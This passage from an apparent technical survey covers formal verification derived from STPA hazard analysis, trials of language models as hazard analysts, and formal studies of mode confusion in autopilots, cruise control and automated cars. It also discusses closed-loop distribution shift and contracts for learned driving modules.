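They generated 487 tests from the model to check actual software, and 197 remained after they removed duplicates. The tests cover every requirement from the STPA, but the paper gives no results from running them. In related work, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner extracted the model directly from the program's source code, which reduces the risk that the model and the program differ. In *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016), they automated more of the process and demonstrated it on a Lego robot with cruise control.

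Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, corrected some of the earlier formulas. For a command *o* that comes too late in a context *c*, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues had used

G((*c* → *o*) ∧ ¬(*c* U *o*)),

where *c* U *o* means that *c* holds until *o* does. Whenever the context arises, the left half requires the command immediately. But an immediate command makes *c* U *o* true, which violates the right half. The formula can therefore hold only if the context never arises. A controller that opened the train doors promptly in every emergency would fail the check. The replacement requires the command at the step when the context begins:

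(*c* → *o*) ∧ G(¬*c* → X(*c* → *o*)),

where X means "at the next step."

Petzold and von Hanxleden also generate a model of the controller automatically, with one state for each command and an initial state in which it sends nothing. They prove that, if the formulas do not conflict, the model satisfies all of them except possibly those against acting too early. To obey those, the controller would need information about what happens next. They also let analysts list desired control actions, because a controller can often be safe without doing anything useful.

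For adaptive cruise control, the result was a four-state model much like one that Abdulkhaleq and colleagues had built by hand. The proof, like G(*s* → ¬*o*) for the train door, covers how the controller responds to its own process model. Someone still has to establish separately that the process model matches conditions on the road.

Another approach uses Event-B, a method for developing a model in stages and proving each stage correct. An *event* can change the model's variables only when a condition called its *guard* is true. Engineers prove that no event can violate an *invariant*, a statement that must always hold. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) applies the method to an autonomous vehicle's safety architecture.

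The invariants could come from STPA's safety constraints. When engineers add detail to an Event-B model, each detailed guard has to imply the original one. For the train door, the original guard might be "the train is stopped" and the detailed one "the speed signal reads zero." The proof tool would then generate an obligation to show that a zero signal implies the train has stopped, and the proof would fail without it. This is the same assumption as before, G(*m* → *s*).

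### Missing from the diagram, missing from the proof

None of these methods can check a variable that nobody included. The hand-built cruise control model had a state for whether the system was switched on, but the generated model did not, because the STPA behind it had no such variable. Thomas gives the example of an analyst who describes a door as either open or closed, a list that looks complete but omits a partially open door.

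A more dangerous gap in the train door's context table is that it includes whether the train is at a platform, but not which side the platform is on. If the controller opens the doors on the wrong side, passengers could step out onto the tracks. The last row of the table still marks opening as safe, because the train is stopped at a platform with nobody in the doorway. None of the three hazards covers this case either, so a controller could satisfy every formula from the table and still open the wrong doors. Thomas's example is deliberately simple, and any railway engineer would notice the problem, but neither the 16 contexts nor a model checker would reveal it.

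A missing feedback path has the same effect. If the control structure does not show that the door controller depends on a speed sensor, nobody will write an assumption about late readings. The model may then use the train's true speed, and the proof will succeed.

### Language models as analysts

Language models might detect such omissions, since their training text describes many more systems than most engineers have worked on, but an early trial was discouraging. Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, gave ChatGPT the handbook and asked for the hazards of a communications satellite. At first it listed component failures, which the handbook does not count as hazards. After two hours and 22 rounds of expert review, it had listed two hazards, while human practitioners had identified three. People new to STPA typically need one to three rounds. Thomas used simple prompts, and models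 have improved greatly since.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o more of the analysis to start from. People supplied the losses, the hazards and a diagram of an aircraft's braking system, and the model generated 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers judged 39 of the actions and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful. That standard seems generous, because 22 of the scenarios, including one about a satellite failing to collect scientific data, concerned hazards from other systems that the researchers had included in the prompt.

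The study did not measure what the model missed. In a separate test, GPT-4o did find an omission in one of the handbook's examples, which lists unnecessary radiation exposure of a non-patient as a hazard but does not link it to the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient." Both items were already on the page, and a missing link between them is easier to find than a missing item.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, use ordinary software to create a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. A language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The model can't skip a type, but it also proposes the control structure that determines the slots. On emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, five models averaged between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Some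 of this difference may come from how often a model marked a slot as not applicable. But with four slots per command, an average of 183 requires at least 46 commands per system, while 45 could come from as few as 12. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) likewise has a language model identify the components before a program lists every unsafe path between them, so the list is complete only for the components the model identified.

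The strongest evidence that models can find something missing comes from Tetteh and colleagues, who applied their tool to AI-assisted tools, including itself. They checked whether the analyses covered eight safeguards, such as logging every call to the model and treating outside text as untrusted. Two strong models covered all eight when analyzing a code-review assistant whose description never mentioned logging or malicious instructions. But the models' own instructions listed the eight safeguards, so they may only have been applying a checklist. Without those instructions, two weaker models still covered an average of 4.7 of the eight when analyzing the original tool. These counts come from a keyword search, which doesn't measure the quality of the analysis.

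Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, compared a language model with experts on a different kind of hazard analysis, using a small manufacturing example. A structured workflow did better than an ordinary language model and took less expert effort than traditional workshops, but its list of hazards was less complete than that of experts working alone.

None of these studies removed a known variable or feedback path from a sound control structure to test whether a model would detect the omission. For the train door, researchers could give a model the context table above and check whether it identifies the side the platform is on as a missing variable.

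## Mode confusion between people and verified automation

The proof about the train door relied on the assumption that whenever the train is moving, the controller's process model shows it moving. If the controller is a person, that assumption is about what the person believes, and an engineer cannot check it by reading a program.

*A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) gives the example of a cordless phone ringing in its cradle. Lifting the handset answers the call, but the owner then presses the receiver button from habit and cuts the caller off. The button's effect depends on the phone's *mode*, a state that determines how a system will respond to later events. The owner's *mental model*, a set of beliefs about how the phone behaves, is the human form of a process model.

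An *automation surprise* occurs when an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expects. A common cause is *mode confusion*, in which the operator is mistaken about which mode the system is in. For example, a phone's owner may press the intended button while mistaken about the phone's mode. The software has no fault, since the phone does what its designers specified, and the owner's finger did not slip.

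A slip can lead to mode confusion. Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025), in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, imagine a driver who tries to switch on hands-free driving but presses the button next to it. The car gives no visible feedback, so the driver lets go of the wheel and the car drifts into the next lane.

In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, France, killing 87 people. According to *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004), the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. But the autopilot was in a mode that controlled vertical speed, in which "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute.

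### A climb that did not stop

Rushby proposed a way to search for such confusions before anyone flies the aircraft. The analyst describes the automation as a *state machine*, a list of states with rules for moving between them, and describes a pilot's plausible mental model of the automation as a second state machine. A model checker then runs both on every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence that makes them diverge.

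*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) uses an example from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. The example is one of five cases in which a crew strayed from its assigned altitude. The autopilot, from an MD-88 airliner, had several *pitch modes* that determined how the aircraft climbed. In vertical speed mode the aircraft climbed at a set rate, and in airspeed mode it climbed at whatever rate kept its airspeed constant. The pilot could also *arm* altitude capture, so that the climb would end at a chosen altitude. Near that altitude, the autopilot entered a separate capture pitch mode to level off smoothly, and disarmed altitude capture as it did so.

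1. Air traffic control cleared the crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed capture, and chose a climb of 2,000 feet per minute.
2. At 4,000 feet, the captain switched to airspeed mode. Three seconds later, the autopilot entered the capture pitch mode and disarmed capture.
3. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned a wheel to set a climb of about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back in vertical speed mode, and now nothing limited the climb.
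4. Passing 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet.

The captain's explanation was also wrong, because capture had armed and then disarmed itself. The only sign was that one window of a display went blank a tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel.

### Running the two machines together

In Rushby's mental model, the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, and capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot turns capture off. The model omits the capture pitch mode, which a pilot could reasonably regard as a detail of how the autopilot levels off.

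Let *b* mean that the pilot believes capture is on, *a* that capture is armed, and *c* that the autopilot is in the capture pitch mode. The aircraft will level off if either *a* or *c* is true, so belief and reality agree when

*b* ⇔ (*a* ∨ *c*).

The model checker found a sequence that breaks this condition in 0.24 seconds:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot believes capture is on? | Agree? |
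|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | **No** |

The model contains no speeds or heights, and it allows impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before coming near it. This makes a finding of no disagreements stronger, because an aircraft that can do only some of what the model allows can't have a disagreement that the model lacks. If the only disagreements are in impossible sequences, the analyst has to add detail to the model.

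### Repairing the autopilot

Leveson and Everett Palmer, who had reported the incident, had already found the problem by hand, using Leveson's list of design features that tend to mislead operators. One of these features is a mode change that nobody commanded. Their fix was to keep capture armed until the aircraft reached the chosen altitude and began to hold it.

Rushby put this repair into the model, and the model checker found a new disagreement. If the pilot armed capture and then told the autopilot to hold its current altitude, the repaired autopilot disarmed capture while the pilot still believed it was armed. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this problem, although they had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals. Rushby changed the design so that holding an altitude left capture armed.

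The next run also showed that a pilot who pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was leveling off would believe that capture was off, though the autopilot would still be flying the leveling-off path. Rushby fixed this by making the button do nothing in the capture pitch mode. The model checker then explored all seven remaining states and found no disagreement.

But this last change altered both machines. In Rushby's rules, a press that the autopilot ignores also leaves the pilot's belief unchanged. A real pilot who pressed the button and assumed it had worked would still be surprised. The clean result therefore depends on the pilot knowing when the button is inactive, and so tracking the pitch mode that the mental model left out.

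A display can help. Rushby added a rule that lets the pilot misremember at any moment whether capture is armed, and the model checker found many disagreements between the pilot's belief and the autopilot's state. Rushby then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and assumed that the pilot reads it before every action. The pilot's belief then matched the autopilot's state after each action. The light would also stay on after an ignored press, so the pilot could see that the press had no effect.

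Rushby presents the method as a way to find design flaws, not to prove that none exist. He did not check the model against a real autopilot, and the method does not cover a pilot who is too busy to look at the light.

### A stricter definition

Rushby's condition requires belief and reality to match exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau think this is too strict. Someone who dials a number knows that either a ringing tone or a busy tone may follow, so neither is a surprise.

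Their definition compares *E*, the behavior the user expects, with *P*, the behavior the user perceives, counting only what matters for safety. Let *T* be the set of event sequences that can occur. Let *R* be the set of pairs consisting of a sequence and a group of events that the system may refuse to perform after it. There is no mode confusion when

*T*(*P*) ⊆ *T*(*E*)  and  *R*(*P*) ⊆ *R*(*E*).

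The first condition means the system never does anything the user thought impossible, and the second means it never fails to do something the user was counting on. If the comparison includes every detail instead of only the safety-relevant ones, the same two conditions rule out automation surprises in general.

By this definition, a driver who has no idea what a car will do can never suffer mode confusion, because the driver considers any behavior possible. Bredereke and Lankenau recognize that keeping many possibilities in mind can overload a person, but they treat this as a separate problem from having a wrong model. So the absence of mode confusion would not show that a person can operate the system safely.

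Their definition leads to four causes of mode confusion. Take the braking car whose planner gives way whenever the driver touches the brake pedal:

- **Wrong knowledge:** the driver does not know that a light touch cancels automatic braking.
- **Wrong simplification:** the driver once knew this but dismissed it as irrelevant to safety.
- **Wrong observation:** the driver does not notice the signal that automatic braking has stopped.
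- **Wrong processing:** the driver knows the rule and notices the signal, but forgets or misapplies the rule in the moment.

Better training might correct the first two, but a driver with perfect knowledge could still miss the signal.

Bredereke and Lankenau applied the definition to a robotic wheelchair that steers around obstacles while its user holds the joystick. For the mental model, they wrote down the beliefs of Lankenau, who had driven it extensively. They found one problem while describing the user's senses. In a turn, the back of the wheelchair swings outward and may come near an obstacle behind the user's head, so the wheelchair brakes for no reason the user can see. They found another with the model checker. Lankenau believed that the wheels always straightened when the wheelchair stopped, but they can stay turned.

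The final check covered about 100,000 states and found no further mode confusion. To get this result, the researchers had corrected the model of Lankenau's beliefs about the wheels and about what a user can see, and had assumed that human senses are fast enough to follow the wheelchair. They point out that the proof holds only for this user, and only until the user's mental model changes.

### Gaps in a cruise control standard

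Mode confusion can also start in a specification, before anyone designs a display. Byrnes and Sturton, in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, modeled the 2018 international standard for adaptive cruise control as a machine with seven modes. These include *speed control*, in which the car keeps to a set speed, *following*, in which it keeps its distance from the car ahead, and *standby*. They then had a program list every violation of four properties that make modes easier to follow:

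| Property | Violations | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The standard determines the next mode | 46 | 24 |
| Variables the driver cannot see do not affect the next mode | 38 | 12 |
| In a given mode, a driver's command always has the same effect | 8 | 8 |
| The mode changes only when the driver does something | 24 | 18 |
| **Total** | **116** | **62** |

The 62 dangerous cases trace back to seven ambiguities in the standard. For example, the standard does not specify whether the cruise control goes to standby or to following when the driver presses the cancel button just as the car ahead slows down. Two carmakers could choose differently and both comply, so a driver who changed cars might expect the new car to brake when it would not.

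Not every violation is a flaw. Adaptive cruise control, for example, has to switch to following when it catches up with a slower car, even though the driver has done nothing. Byrnes and Sturton rely on the display to show the driver such changes. Their earlier poster, *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (2019), adds that some ambiguity is desirable because a car can give its driver too much information.

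The number of dangerous cases also depends on the traffic they modeled. They counted a violation as dangerous if acting on the wrong mode could cause a crash that an unconfused driver would avoid, in any of eight traffic scenarios. The cars start only 4.5 meters apart, and a confused driver always corrects the mistake after 1.5 seconds. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 4.33 meters per second squared, the hardest braking in the model, while the driver behind keeps going at the same speed. In 1.5 seconds the gap shrinks by

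½ × 4.33 × 1.5² = 4.9 meters,

so the cars collide before the driver reacts. A longer starting gap would make some of these cases harmless. On the other hand, real drivers may take much longer than 1.5 seconds to realize their mistake.

### Recent cases on the road

While testing a BMW 740d near Düsseldorf, Van der Ploeg and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO found a case where the car followed its rules but still confused its driver. The car can drive itself in slow motorway traffic while the driver does something else, but the driver must take over when prompted. In one test, the traffic ahead sped up seconds after the system came on, and the car prompted the driver to take over. The driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond.

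The driver's hands were touching the steering wheel without gripping it. Under the UN regulation for such systems, the accelerator can end automated driving only if the driver is also holding the wheel. The car complied with this rule, but the driver had thought that accelerating was a way of taking over. Van der Ploeg and colleagues note that if this counts as a defect, the regulation may be a cause of mode confusion. They suggest that the car could give an audible reminder to grip the wheel when the driver presses the accelerator.

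They also found that studying the manual could mislead a driver. After reading it, they expected the hands-free mode to come on automatically when conditions allowed, but on the road it came on only after the driver let go of the wheel.

This was a small trial, and other drivers took over without difficulty when they did not need to accelerate. But earlier road studies suggest that confusion is common. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe one in which a researcher drove a Tesla Model S for six months and found that mode confusion was the most frequent problem. In another, drivers thought the car was steering when it was not, and often realized this only when a researcher pointed it out. None of this confusion led to a hazard, so the studies provide little evidence about how often mode confusion causes crashes.

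Several kinds of automation in one car make mode confusion worse. Novakazi et al. (2025) report that drivers of such cars are often unsure which mode is active, and Mohammad et al. warn that drivers may overlook a mode entirely. Yet de Goede, Cleij and colleagues (2025), who studied mode confusion for the Dutch government, say the process for approving new vehicles does not yet seriously consider how well driver and system work together.

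After a crash, it can be hard to establish which mode the driver thought the car was in, because the position of a pedal shows only what the driver did. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. US investigators found that the driver had overridden the driver-assistance system (Shepardson, 2026, *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*). The driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, but told police that the self-driving software was on (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

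Condon also describes a separate investigation that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million Teslas. It began after crashes in fog and other low-visibility conditions, when the software did not warn drivers that they needed to take over. Without a warning, a driver may have no feedback to correct a mistaken belief.

### Can a contract cover the operator?

Rushby's light amounts to a contract for the pilot. The contract assumes that the light is correct and guarantees that the pilot's belief is correct after every action, provided the pilot reads the light first. Contract theory can treat a person as a component like any other, but it is difficult to show that the person meets the contract.

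A brake supplier can test a sample of brakes and expect the rest to behave much the same, but pilots differ. A pilot who always reads the mode light in a quiet climb may also miss it during a busy approach. Lapses tend to occur together. If a tired driver is slow both to notice a warning and to remember which mode the car is in, multiplying the two error rates as if they were independent will underestimate the risk. People also change their habits as they get used to automation, so a result from their first week may not hold a year later.

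Researchers have formalized parts of the problem. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), Wang and Pinto reviewed formal models of people's tasks, thinking, errors and beliefs. A task model breaks a job into steps, and the analyst has to add possible errors by hand. A cognitive model can show why an error occurs, but it is more complex and so harder to verify. Formal models of workload are rare. *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2013) uses a model checker to analyze a model of driver fatigue, based on observed behavior, together with models of the car and its environment.

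Wang and Pinto found little work that applies logics of knowledge and belief to human operators, although these logics seem well suited to expressing assumptions about what an operator believes. In their standard form, they rest on the assumption that people know every logical consequence of what they know. One group added degrees of belief to such a logic and applied it to the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447. Their model reproduced the conclusion that the pilots had stopped believing any of the cockpit displays. This shows that the logic can describe a known confusion, which is much easier than predicting a new one. Wang and Pinto also found that most of the formal models they compared cannot handle uncertainty, and that it is still difficult to determine a real operator's mental model accurately.

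Testing the assumption directly is not much easier. Van der Ploeg and colleagues conclude that no single method measures mode confusion reliably. Questionnaires depend on how people interpret the questions, and a slow reaction may come from fatigue or distraction rather than mode confusion.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by writing a contract that assumes less about the person. If the planner in the braking car keeps braking unless the driver brakes harder, a light touch on the pedal is harmless whatever the driver believes. Engineers can verify that rule without modeling the driver's beliefs.

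This approach has a limit wherever people need to be able to override the automation, because a confused person can use the override too. A car that ignored a full press of the accelerator during automatic braking would be safer for a driver who had mistaken the accelerator for the brake, but more dangerous for one trying to get off a railway crossing.

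## Learned modules that change each other's inputs

Engineers can learn little about the braking car's perception module by reading its program, because the module's behavior comes from example data, so they test it on images. But what the images show depends on where the car was when they were taken, which the planner largely determines.

Suppose the engineers want to know how often the module overestimates the distance by more than three meters. They collect test images with a planner that brakes early and gently, so the camera is usually level and far from the obstacle. The module makes a large error in 0.1 percent of distant views. In close views, where the obstacle fills much of the image and the car's nose is dipping, it does so 5 percent of the time. Only 2 percent of the test images are close views, so the measured error rate is

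0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2%.

The carmaker then releases a planner that brakes later and harder, to avoid needless stops. Close views now make up 20 percent of the images, and the error rate becomes

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% ≈ 1.1%.

The module, the roads and the weather are unchanged. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) call this effect *closed-loop distribution shift* in *Perceive With Confidence*.

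### The consistency condition

Let *D*(π) be the mix of situations the car meets when planner π is in charge, and let *e*(*x*) be the module's error in situation *x*. The engineers measured that

Pr[*e*(*x*) > 3 m] ≤ 0.002 for *x* drawn from *D*(old),

but the new car needs the same limit for *x* drawn from *D*(new). In the language of contracts, the measured guarantee assumes inputs from *D*(old). If the engineers write this assumption down, the compatibility check fails, because the new planner doesn't guarantee such inputs. If they record only "wrong in at most 0.2 percent of images," the check passes.

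Updating the number once may not be enough, because designers may respond to a higher error rate by giving the planner a larger safety margin, which changes the mix of situations again. So the guarantee has to meet a *consistency condition*: its assumption must hold in the environment that the finished system produces.

If no set of situations becomes more probable by more than δ, the error rate can't rise by more than δ, but this general bound is usually too loose to help. In the example, the share of close views rises from 2 to 20 percent, so δ is at least 18 percentage points. The bound therefore allows an error rate of 18 percent, while the true rate is 1.1 percent.

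An analyst can at least raise the question in a hazard analysis. If the control structure includes the developers, as Qi and colleagues propose, the analyst could treat the release of a new planner as a control action and list it as unsafe when the perception tests were run with the old planner.

Dixit and colleagues measured the effect with a simulated robot that had to cross rooms containing chairs. They set the safety margin around detected chairs so that errors, averaged over rooms and positions, would stay within 15 percent. They then changed one parameter in the planner to give more weight to the remaining distance to the goal. The share of rooms in which the robot mistook part of a chair for free space rose from 54 to 64 percent, while collisions fell from 14 to 2 percent. With 100 rooms per planner, the rise in errors could be due to chance. But both planners had error rates far above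 the permitted 15 percent, and the collision results show that a perception error rate alone does not determine safety, because an error matters only if the planner acts on it.

### How small errors compound

A learned module can also shift its own inputs. Suppose the car's planner is learned too, by training it to copy a human driver. In situations the human reached, the planner chooses a different action from the human's with probability ε, averaged over the steps of a drive. After one mistake, the car may be in a situation the human never reached and the training data don't cover, and the planner may keep making mistakes until the drive ends.

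Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that if the penalty at each step is at most 1, the copy's total penalty over *T* steps can exceed the human's by up to ε*T*². With ε = 0.0001 and *T* = 1,000, which is 50 seconds at 20 decisions per second, the extra penalty can reach 100. Because ε is an average over steps, the planner could make all its initial mistakes at the first step, with a probability of 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1, and never recover. One drive in ten would then incur the full penalty at all 1,000 steps, for an average of 100 per drive.

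The usual remedy is to collect data where the learned planner goes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learned planner drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reached, and the planner trains again on all the data so far. If a planner makes mistakes with probability ε in the situations it produces itself, the extra cost is at most

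*uT*ε,

where *u* is the most that a single mistake can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With *u* = 1 and the same numbers as before, this is 0.1 instead of 100.

That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the remedy. The ε in the second formula is the planner's error rate on its own drives, so the figure of 0.1 assumes that the extra training has already reduced that rate to 0.0001. Also, *u* is small only if the expert can recover from a mistake. Once it is too late for the car to brake in time, a single mistake may be as bad as making mistakes for the rest of the drive. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, a 2020 analysis of such worst cases, proves that consulting an expert cannot always improve on plain copying.

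The quadratic bound uses only the error rate per step, but recordings of whole drives contain more information. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a learner that applies one rule at every step and can represent the expert's rule. After training on *n* recorded drives with a suitable objective, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows in proportion to *T*/*n* rather than *T*²/*n*. The analysis bounds the chance that a drive contains any mistake, and under these conditions the bound does not grow with the drive's length. If the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, as human drivers do, the quadratic growth can return.

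The following year, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved a much worse result in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. A learner that copies a continuous action, such as a steering angle, will always be slightly off, whereas it can often match an expert's move in a board game exactly. They show that for some systems the error of a smooth, deterministic copy grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the expert is also smooth and deterministic and the system damps out disturbances by itself. For scale, a deviation of one millimeter that grew by 1 percent per step would reach 21 meters after 1,000 steps.

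In their construction, the recordings fit two different systems, and any policy that copies the expert well makes one of the two unstable. When they simulated such a system, sending no commands at all eventually worked better than every learned policy they tried. The proof shows that such systems exist but doesn't show that driving is one of them. It also leaves open several ways to avoid the instability. The policy can commit to several actions at a time or choose among actions at random in a way that depends on the situation, or the expert's recordings can cover a wide enough range of situations.

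### Offline scores and closed-loop driving

In an *offline* or *open-loop* test, a driving model makes a plan from a recorded scene, and a program scores the plan. In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives, and its actions determine its next inputs.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects 269 turns at junctions from three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives. On NAVSIM, a widely used offline benchmark, the four models with a score planned 86 to 95 percent of turns successfully under a strict rule. When the same models drove the turns in the simulators, they passed 9 to 68 percent under a more lenient rule, depending on the model and the simulator. The recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 percent.

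One of their measurements nearly isolates the shift. They placed one model at the positions the human driver had reached inside a junction and checked the point it planned to reach two seconds later. That point was more than a meter from the human's path in 2 to 3 percent of images, compared with 12 percent when the model drove on from its own positions.

They also found which small errors matter. Rotating the car four degrees toward the model's weak side as it entered the junction made the model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed. Moving the car five centimeters sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. Rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error, usually by less than two degrees, corrected 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction corrected three.

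Corrective data greatly improved a lane-keeping model that could barely turn. Training on human recordings raised its pass rate in one simulator from 19 to 51 percent, and training on situations it had reached itself, with a program supplying the corrections, raised the rate to 76 percent. A further round, aimed at a weakness the researchers had just found, was disappointing. They pushed the car off its line and taught the model to return. It then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a model that trained equally long without the new data, but it was no better at undisturbed turns, where its own errors differed from the pushes the researchers had chosen.

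*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same team, describes the lane-keeping model in more detail. The team left the image-processing part unchanged and retrained only 5 percent of the parameters. Before retraining, the model scored zero in 247 of 433 simulated scenes, usually because it crashed or left the road. That number fell to 91 after training on human recordings and to about 35 after training on the model's own. The model scored lower than a rival on NAVSIM (88.5 against 93.7) but higher in closed loop (0.907 against 0.349). The closed-loop comparison is partly unfair, because the rival had not trained in that simulator. To meet the consistency condition, the team ran the model behind the final system's speed-control software in most rounds of data collection, so that the situations in the training data would match those in use.

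Distribution shift explains only part of the gap. Five of the seven models in the study of turns had a "home" simulator, which their developers had used or reported results on. These models passed an average of 64 percent of turns there and 36 percent elsewhere. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) gives another cause. A plan can be close to the human's recorded positions and still be hard for the car's controller to follow. Smoothing such plans improved closed-loop driving enough to win a competition. According to a survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), offline scores often penalize a reasonable plan just because the human did something else.

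Some offline scores predict how well a model drives much better than others. In 2018, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* reported that the average error in predicting an expert's actions was only very weakly related to driving quality. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for more recent models. For seven of them, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the human's path and closed-loop score, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. (The seven pairs in their table give −0.14.) NAVSIM's overall score, which is based on a four-second simulation of each plan that checks for collisions and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop score across eight models. Its collision component alone reached only 0.45, partly because the models'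 collision scores were nearly all the same and partly because the closed-loop score also penalizes slow driving, so it doesn't measure safety alone.

The best evidence for component tests comes from object detectors. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) put 16 detectors into the same driving system and found that every offline measure of detection quality correlated highly with driving outcomes, in one case at 0.85. But the researchers calculated those measures from logs of the closed-loop drives, so each detector was scored on situations its own system had produced, and the consistency condition held. The result suggests that component scores can be informative when engineers test the component in the right situations, but they can't collect those logs until the rest of the car exists.

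### Writing a contract for perception

Engineers can write contracts for the modules and monitor them while the car drives, instead of comparing scores. *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta) did this in the CARLA driving simulator. The perception contract required the car to locate other vehicles in the correct lane and within two meters of their true position along the road. The control contract required it to brake whenever its own estimates showed danger. Other contracts covered the surroundings, for example that other cars would not cut in too closely. A model checker proved that these contracts together ruled out hitting a car in front.

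They then ran an existing learned driving system through 288 simulated highway drives, and it crashed in 62. In the dangerous moments just before those crashes, perception broke its contract in 58 cases and control did in 52. These counts are useful for finding faults, but they don't establish that the violations caused the crashes. By the researchers' test, the car still had room to stop when the danger began in only one of the 62 cases, usually because another car had cut in too close. Perception also broke its contract at some point in 169 of the 288 drives, and most of those 169 ended without a crash.

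In three crashes, the car met all its contracts. Each time, another vehicle changing lanes had struck it from behind and dragged it along. The simulator's sensor recorded a frontal collision, but the contracts defined a crash as running into a car ahead, and no car was ahead. Goyal and colleagues treat this as a mistake in how they translated "crash" into the simulator.

Other definitions also caused trouble. The first version of the contracts represented each car as a point, so a car with its center in the next lane and one corner in ours would not have counted as ahead. The researchers rewrote the definition in terms of corners. They also limited "ahead" to 20 meters, because the learned system detected nothing beyond that. This limit avoids requiring detections the module can't make, but it makes the contract less useful for safety. At the deceleration they assumed, 4.6 meters per second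 squared, a car can stop within 20 meters only from speeds below about 49 km/h. On a highway, a perception module could satisfy this contract and still report a stationary car too late.

All these definitions concern the positions of cars, which a simulator provides exactly. On a real road, the module's input is an image. Programmers need a learned module because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show an obstacle 40 meters away. This makes perception harder to verify than a brake controller, whose inputs and outputs are quantities that engineers can define.

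### Guarantees that survive a new planner

A *worst-case* contract avoids the problem caused by the shift. Suppose the module's error is at most three meters in every situation in a stated set *S*, such as all distances up to 60 meters, speeds up to 20 meters per second and camera tilts up to two degrees. A new planner may bring the car into the difficult parts of *S* more often, but the limit holds there too. The planner's contract then has to keep the car inside *S*. The two contracts depend on each other, but the reasoning is sound if the car starts in *S*. The first estimate is within three meters, so the planner keeps the car in *S* for the next step, where the estimate is again within three meters.

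Establishing such a contract for a real camera is the hard part, because engineers need a description of every image the camera could produce in *S*, including every kind of obstacle, paint, shadow and dirt on the lens. Akinwande and colleagues' proofs for the simulated braking car cover every situation in the cells they verified, but only for images from their generator.

Dixit and colleagues found a cheaper guarantee that also holds for every planner of a suitable kind. They keep the probability but change what it refers to. In each of 400 simulated rooms, they worked out how much the boxes around detected chairs must grow to cover every visible chair from all 2,000 positions the planner might use. Then they chose a margin large enough for at least 85 percent of new rooms:

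Pr over rooms[the enlarged boxes cover the chairs from *every* position] ≥ 0.85.

A planner chooses positions but not the room, so replacing the planner cannot invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee requires a margin of 75 centimeters, compared with 5 centimeters when averaging over positions. With the wider margin, the robot had no collisions under either planner. The researchers also tested a four-legged robot in a real room, with the chairs arranged in 30 different ways. It stayed safe in 90 percent of trials with the wider margin, but hit a chair in half of the trials with the averaged margin.

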